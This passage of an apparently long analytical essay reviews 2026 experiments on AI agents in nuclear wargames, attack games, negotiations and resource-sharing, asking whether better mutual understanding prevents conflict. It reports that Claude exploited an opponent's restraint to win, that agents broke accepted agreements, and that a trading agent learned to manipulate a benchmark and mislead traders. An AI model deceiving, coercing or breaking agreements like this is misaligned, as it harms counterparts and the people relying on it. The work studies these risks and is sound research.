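The clearest description of a spiral came from Claude, in a game against Gemini under the first-strike scenario. Claude opened by sending its forces home, citing uncertain intelligence. On turn 4 it wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as preparations to attack, and it de-escalated again. Gemini responded by standing down, as the spiral model predicts a frightened opponent will. Claude then gradually escalated past Gemini and won. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other's threats highly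 credible, but this made neither more careful, and the game went nuclear by turn 4 and was over by turn 7.

### A game in which attack pays

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each round, two agents running on the same model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The program stops after ten rounds, but the agents don't know how many there will be. Chupilkin changed one thing at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten rounds, or letting them send non-binding public messages. He ran 320 games, 20 for each model in each version. The table shows how many ended in war.

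| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **81.3%** | **100%** | **42.5%** |

Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but his prompt ranks attacking a peaceful opponent above mutual peace, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's main reason not to attack a peaceful opponent is therefore that attacking gives up any further rounds of peace. In the three-agent version, GPT-5 reasoned that attacking brings the best outcome if the others do nothing and avoids the worst if they attack. This argument holds whatever the agent believes about the others, so a war that follows from it is not evidence of misperception.

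This is clearest in the games with a known end. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so each agent can expect an attack. That removes the reason to wait in round nine, then in round eight, and so on back to the first. Gemini went through these steps explicitly. In 52 of the 80 games both agents attacked in the same round, so any agent in those games that had expected to be attacked was correct.

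Adding a third agent raises the chance of war even if no agent becomes more suspicious, because there is one more agent that might attack. If agents chose independently and attacked as often as they did in the basic game, about 71 per cent of three-agent games would end in war. The actual figure was 81.3 per cent, and most of the difference came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game. Sonnet also wrote more anxiously in its notes about attacks by others, which is some evidence that its beliefs had changed.

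Messages between agents seem to provide the best evidence that changing beliefs can prevent conflict. Chupilkin concludes that messages let agents signal their intentions and build trust. For instance, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before attacking, to rule out surprise attacks.

The timing does not support this explanation of the fall in wars. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game and 33 of the 34 in the messaging games began in the first round. The fall therefore came almost entirely before agents had read any messages. Games that got past the first round nearly always stayed peaceful to the end even without messages (28 of 29, compared with 46 of 47 with messages).

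The difference was that agents knew they would be able to talk. This may have led each to expect the other to hold back, which would be a change in belief. Or a prompt that mentions public messages may simply make a model more inclined to cooperate. Chupilkin recorded the agents' reasoning but did not ask them to forecast each other's moves, so his results cannot separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by collecting forecasts before the first move. It could also test the effect of the messages themselves by delivering them before that move.

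### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the games themselves cause AI players to escalate. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

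League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the matter. Unlike the models in their game, Payne's had specified goals and picked from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Payne's prompts fit their suspicion. In every game, Payne designated one side as the aggressor. The prompt for the alliance scenario said that backing down would make partners defect, and in another scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne found it remarkable that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but these prompts make that less surprising.

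League and Dawson contrast their results with Payne's, writing that he found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his games. Payne does give that figure, but his tables don't quite establish it. Actions scored at 450 or more occurred in 86 per cent of Claude's games, 79 per cent of Gemini's and 64 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Since each game has two players, these rates are consistent with at least one side reaching 450 in 20 of the 21 games. One game, GPT-5.2 against itself, never went above 125. However, the actions scored at 450 or more include threats to destroy cities (850) and final warnings (950), in which nobody fires a weapon, and actions that reached 450 only because of an accident. The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95 per cent.

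A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make an action more severe than intended. Payne himself reports that these accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. A more neutral design would have let some accidents make actions milder.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. If Panda and Reddie are right, models may have learned a picture of nuclear powers that was designed to frighten adversaries. That could make the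 models overestimate an opponent's aggression and escalate more readily themselves.

Training data alone cannot explain why the same GPT-5.2 was so much more aggressive in games with deadlines. It also doesn't easily explain the results of Jensen and colleagues, who tested eight models, including GPT-5.2. When given a single question about a crisis and a fixed set of answers, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. These models faced no opponent and had no territory to lose over many turns. The comparison suggests that the structure of the game matters a great deal, but doesn't show which part of the structure is responsible.

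A model that escalates because of its instructions or training may still be judging its opponent correctly. Payne's escalation figures are therefore weaker evidence of misperception than his forecasts are. They are also a poor guide to how an agent buying oak would behave, since it gains nothing just by acting more drastically than its rival. The mistake that Claude and Gemini made at the deadline could more easily occur among agents buying oak. For example, a rival that has always shared the sawmill's stock may stop sharing when the rival's owner is about to miss a delivery.

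Panda and Reddie add that games between models reveal more about the models than about human leaders, which is less of a drawback for studying how AI agents behave. But all these experiments used models older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may forecast each other differently. None of these studies documents a real-world conflict in which one AI agent misjudged another.

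## Would a better understanding of other agents prevent conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues name understanding as one of four capabilities that help agents cooperate, along with communication, commitment and institutions. An agent has understanding when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, how others will behave, or the reasons for that behaviour, such as others' beliefs and preferences. The agent doesn't need to reason about any of these. An evolved tit-for-tat strategy would qualify, because it suits the way others respond even if it involves no explicit prediction.

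Dafoe and colleagues distinguish understanding of four things: the world, behaviour, preferences, and beliefs about beliefs. In the oak case, the world includes the coming storm, which the second agent might have inferred from its rival's sudden order. Understanding behaviour means knowing what the rival will do when it finds the sawmill empty. Understanding preferences means knowing whether it wants a safe stock or a competitor without timber, and understanding beliefs about beliefs includes knowing whether it realises that its order looks hostile. An agent that knew the other's full strategy would in principle need nothing else to find a way to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues think an agent can rarely learn this strategy from behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies and the other side may have reason to mislead. It therefore helps to know what causes the behaviour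 as well.

This is close to Jervis's subject, but Dafoe and colleagues do not cite his work on misperception. They cite only his *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, in a footnote on signals and indices. An agent can fake a signal, though some signals take a lot of effort to fake, such as a good grade in a hard course. An index is behaviour that an agent cannot fake. If the first oak agent writes "we are only preparing for the storm", that is a signal, because a hostile agent could send the same message just as easily. A tamper-proof reading from the workshop's stockroom would be an index of how much oak the firm holds.

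### Why smarter agents may still fail to agree

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests in a footnote that AI systems, if robust enough, could make fewer of the errors of judgement that worsen human conflicts, because they can take in more information, consider more outcomes and give calibrated estimates. The footnote cites a 2017 work by Jervis, presumably the reissue of his 1976 book.

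Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about information asymmetries, in which one agent has private information that bears on a joint decision. For example, a buyer cannot simply take the owner's word that a used car is sound, so a sale that would benefit both may fall through. They expect limits on how much agents can communicate to matter less as AI improves, leaving agents' incentives to keep secrets as the main obstacle. They conclude that general progress in AI may not fix bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

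The earlier bargaining example shows the problem. A makes a single offer to B, which accepts nothing below 60 if it is strong but will take 20 if it is weak. If B could prove its strength, A would offer exactly what B would accept and they would never fight. But B would still end up with 60 or 20, so A would keep everything they saved by not fighting, and B would have no reason to take the trouble to prove its strength. If A thought B was more than two thirds likely to be strong, it would offer 60 to be safe, and a weak B would lose 40 if A found out it was weak. Making A more intelligent would not help if a weak B could behave just like a strong one until A made its offer.

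### When agents know what the other side wants

Experimenters can tell an agent what the other side wants and see what changes. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3-235B agents negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had randomly drawn priorities. Depending on the condition, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. In the table, a score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means the agent's ideal deal. The scores appear to cover only negotiations that ended in agreement.

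| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, and even uninformed agents did better than chance. But sellers tended to concede what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything they valued in return. The first price named also predicted the final price far better than how much either side cared about price did. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down a concession and a matching demand before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides were informed, the share of failed negotiations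 rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

Knowledge that gives its holder an advantage does not necessarily prevent conflict. When a seller concedes too much, the buyer gains, so the outcome is not a conflict. Conflict would show up as deals that could have been better for both sides, or as no deal at all. Knowledge did reduce the first kind of waste. When both sides were informed, the average distance between their deal and the nearest efficient one fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on the same scale.

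Being informed did not help the agents reach more deals. When only the seller was informed, failures rose from 13 to 22 per cent of negotiations. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, their combined average score fell from about 0.95 to 0.87, even though the completed deals were slightly better. These differences could be due to chance, since the failure rate also varied when neither side was informed, and was only 5 per cent in a second set of negotiations. But informing both sides did not reduce failures in either set.

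Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a game closer to the oak case. Two agents send each other up to five messages each, then buy materials for private projects from a limited stock. If their combined orders exceed the stock, neither gets anything. Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information, so the difficulty of the puzzle could not explain a failure.

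The agents ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds overall, but in 24.7 per cent when their goals clashed most and 6.9 per cent when their goals were fully compatible. Exchanging messages reduced over-ordering from 78 per cent of rounds to about 31 per cent when models played copies of themselves and their goals clashed most.

In another 120 games, Yao and colleagues showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start. A language model judged whether the agents had mismatched beliefs and whether they broke agreements. Its judgments matched those of human annotators only moderately well, so the two rows based on them are less reliable than the others.

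| Share of rounds with | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched beliefs | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Orders exceeding the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| A broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| The best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Mismatched beliefs almost disappeared, but about two thirds of the excess orders remained. Excess orders fell more sharply, from 11.2 to 3.8 per cent of rounds, when goals clashed most and the partners stayed the same.

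Many of the failures in the main experiment followed an apparent agreement. In some transcripts, an agent proposed a split and then calculated its order from scratch, ignoring its own proposal. In others, it switched to a more profitable order after its partner had accepted. In both cases, the partner held a false belief about what the agent would do, not about what it wanted. Showing agents each other's projects improved their understanding of preferences but did not correct this misunderstanding of behaviour.

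The agents were good at repairing failures they could see. After ordering too much, they almost never repeated the same orders, and 83 per cent of the rounds that followed earned them something. They were worse at noticing that an acceptable result could be improved, and after an acceptable round they repeated exactly the same orders 29 per cent of the time. Seeing each other's projects raised this rate from 23 to 47 per cent for Qwen and GPT-5 mini, because they settled on a plan early and then stopped negotiating.

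### Knowing without acting

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked inside language models for the point where knowledge gets lost. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict a hidden fact about a game, such as an opponent's card, from a language model's internal activity. In four of five tasks, the probe was more accurate than the language model's own answer when asked directly. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B therefore carried information about their opponents that was missing from their answers.

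These internal estimates got worse when the model had to combine several steps of inference. They also responded less and less to new evidence. By the tenth round of a repeated game, the correlation between the model's updates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. Jervis thought decision-makers are more often too closed to new evidence than too open to it, and these models developed the same tendency even though they had no policy to defend.

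The models lost more when turning beliefs into actions. In a repeated game against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, replying to its internal estimate would have captured 96 per cent of the available improvement. One trivial cause was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A". Giving a model its own internal estimate in the prompt changed its choices but did not consistently raise its payoff.

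These models were fairly small, and the prompt told them to answer with a single letter, which left little room for reasoning. The gap was narrower in stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. Progress in AI may well remove this weakness but would leave the incentive to keep secrets in place.

Removing private information could even strengthen the incentive to hide it. Cosentino and colleagues write that a seller that fully exploited its knowledge of a buyer would choose the deal that was best for itself and leave the buyer barely better off than if it had walked away. A buyer that expected this would have good reason to hide its priorities, and the two sides would again be bargaining with private information.

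### Proof instead of promises

One remedy is verifiable disclosure, in which an agent proves a fact about itself instead of asserting it. Sometimes the option of proof is enough to reveal everything. Suppose three used cars are worth $10,000, $8,000 and $6,000, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart offers the average, $8,000. The owner of the best car shows an inspection report to get a better price. A car without a report is then worth $7,000 on average, so the owner of the $8,000 car shows a report too. The buyer can then infer that the car without a report is the $6,000 one.

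This fails when the proof would reveal too much. In an example from Clifton, a country could prove its military strength only by revealing a secret technology that its rival could use against it. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this by having the country reveal everything only if the rival first commits not to exploit the secret and to settle the dispute by a lottery whose odds match each side's true chance of winning. Clifton cites a result he published with Anthony DiGiovanni in 2022, which shows that agents that can disclose and commit in this way always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing, though they could still fail to coordinate on it.

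AI systems might be able to understand each other more easily than governments can. Clifton suggests that two systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would then report back only what the two sides needed to reach a deal.

He also gives reasons why even very capable systems might lack these tools, at least at first. Building a more transparent successor could take time, and an agent in a race might not want to fall behind. Systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another. There may also be no short description of what a complex system would fight over, so its rival might have to run simulations that need a lot of computation, and might still doubt that it had received the real information. Partial progress could also do harm, because agents whose threats become somewhat more credible may decide to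 carry out more of them.

The probes used by Sobotka and colleagues are an early form of inspection, but the team could train them only because it had access to the models' internal activity and already knew the hidden facts. An inspector who read such a model's beliefs correctly could still mispredict what it would do. When the team altered a model's internal belief about its opponent's strategy, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

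### When accuracy hurts

Some cooperation depends on agents not fully understanding each other. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times. Reasoning back from the last round, as Gemini did in Chupilkin's games with a known end, leads both to defect from the start. But each step back requires more knowledge of the other agent. To defect in round two, each must know that the other knows which round is the last. To defect in round one, each must also know that the other knows that it knows this. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the chain of knowledge is shorter than the game, this reasoning cannot fully undo cooperation. Better understanding completes the chain, and with the payoffs used earlier, each agent then gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get from cooperating throughout.

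False beliefs can also support cooperation between states. The political scientist Eric Grynaviski argued in *Constructive Illusions* (2014) that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the détente of the 1970s partly because each wrongly believed they understood their agreements the same way. With a more accurate view, they would have discovered their disagreements.

In the security dilemma from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work, a shared error can leave players better off. With the payoffs used earlier, an ordinary player chooses peace only if it thinks the chance of facing a bad opponent is below one third. If the true chance is 40 per cent, ordinary players who know this are all hostile and get 0. If they all wrongly put the chance at 20 per cent, they choose peace, and each gets 1 against another ordinary player and −1 against a bad opponent. Their average is then 0.6 × 1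 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, which is higher than if they knew the true chance. This peace is fragile, because a single player who learned the true odds could raise its own average to 0.3 by turning hostile.

An agent can also use its understanding of others to deceive and threaten them. Dafoe and colleagues note that knowing a target's weaknesses helps an agent coerce it, and that an agent that learns to make its messages believable can use the same skill to lie. Claude similarly exploited its opponent's expectation of restraint in Payne's tournament. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a trading agent, trained only to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market.

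Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widely shared gains in these skills to be good on balance. If both sides get better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as training both players in a chess match gives neither an advantage, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They say this argument applies best to coercion that transfers wealth without destroying it. It also depends on the gains being widely shared, and Hammond and colleagues warn that differences in model size and training data may make it easier for one AI system to deceive another. A furniture maker with a cheap buying agent could be worse off if its rival's agent improved much faster.
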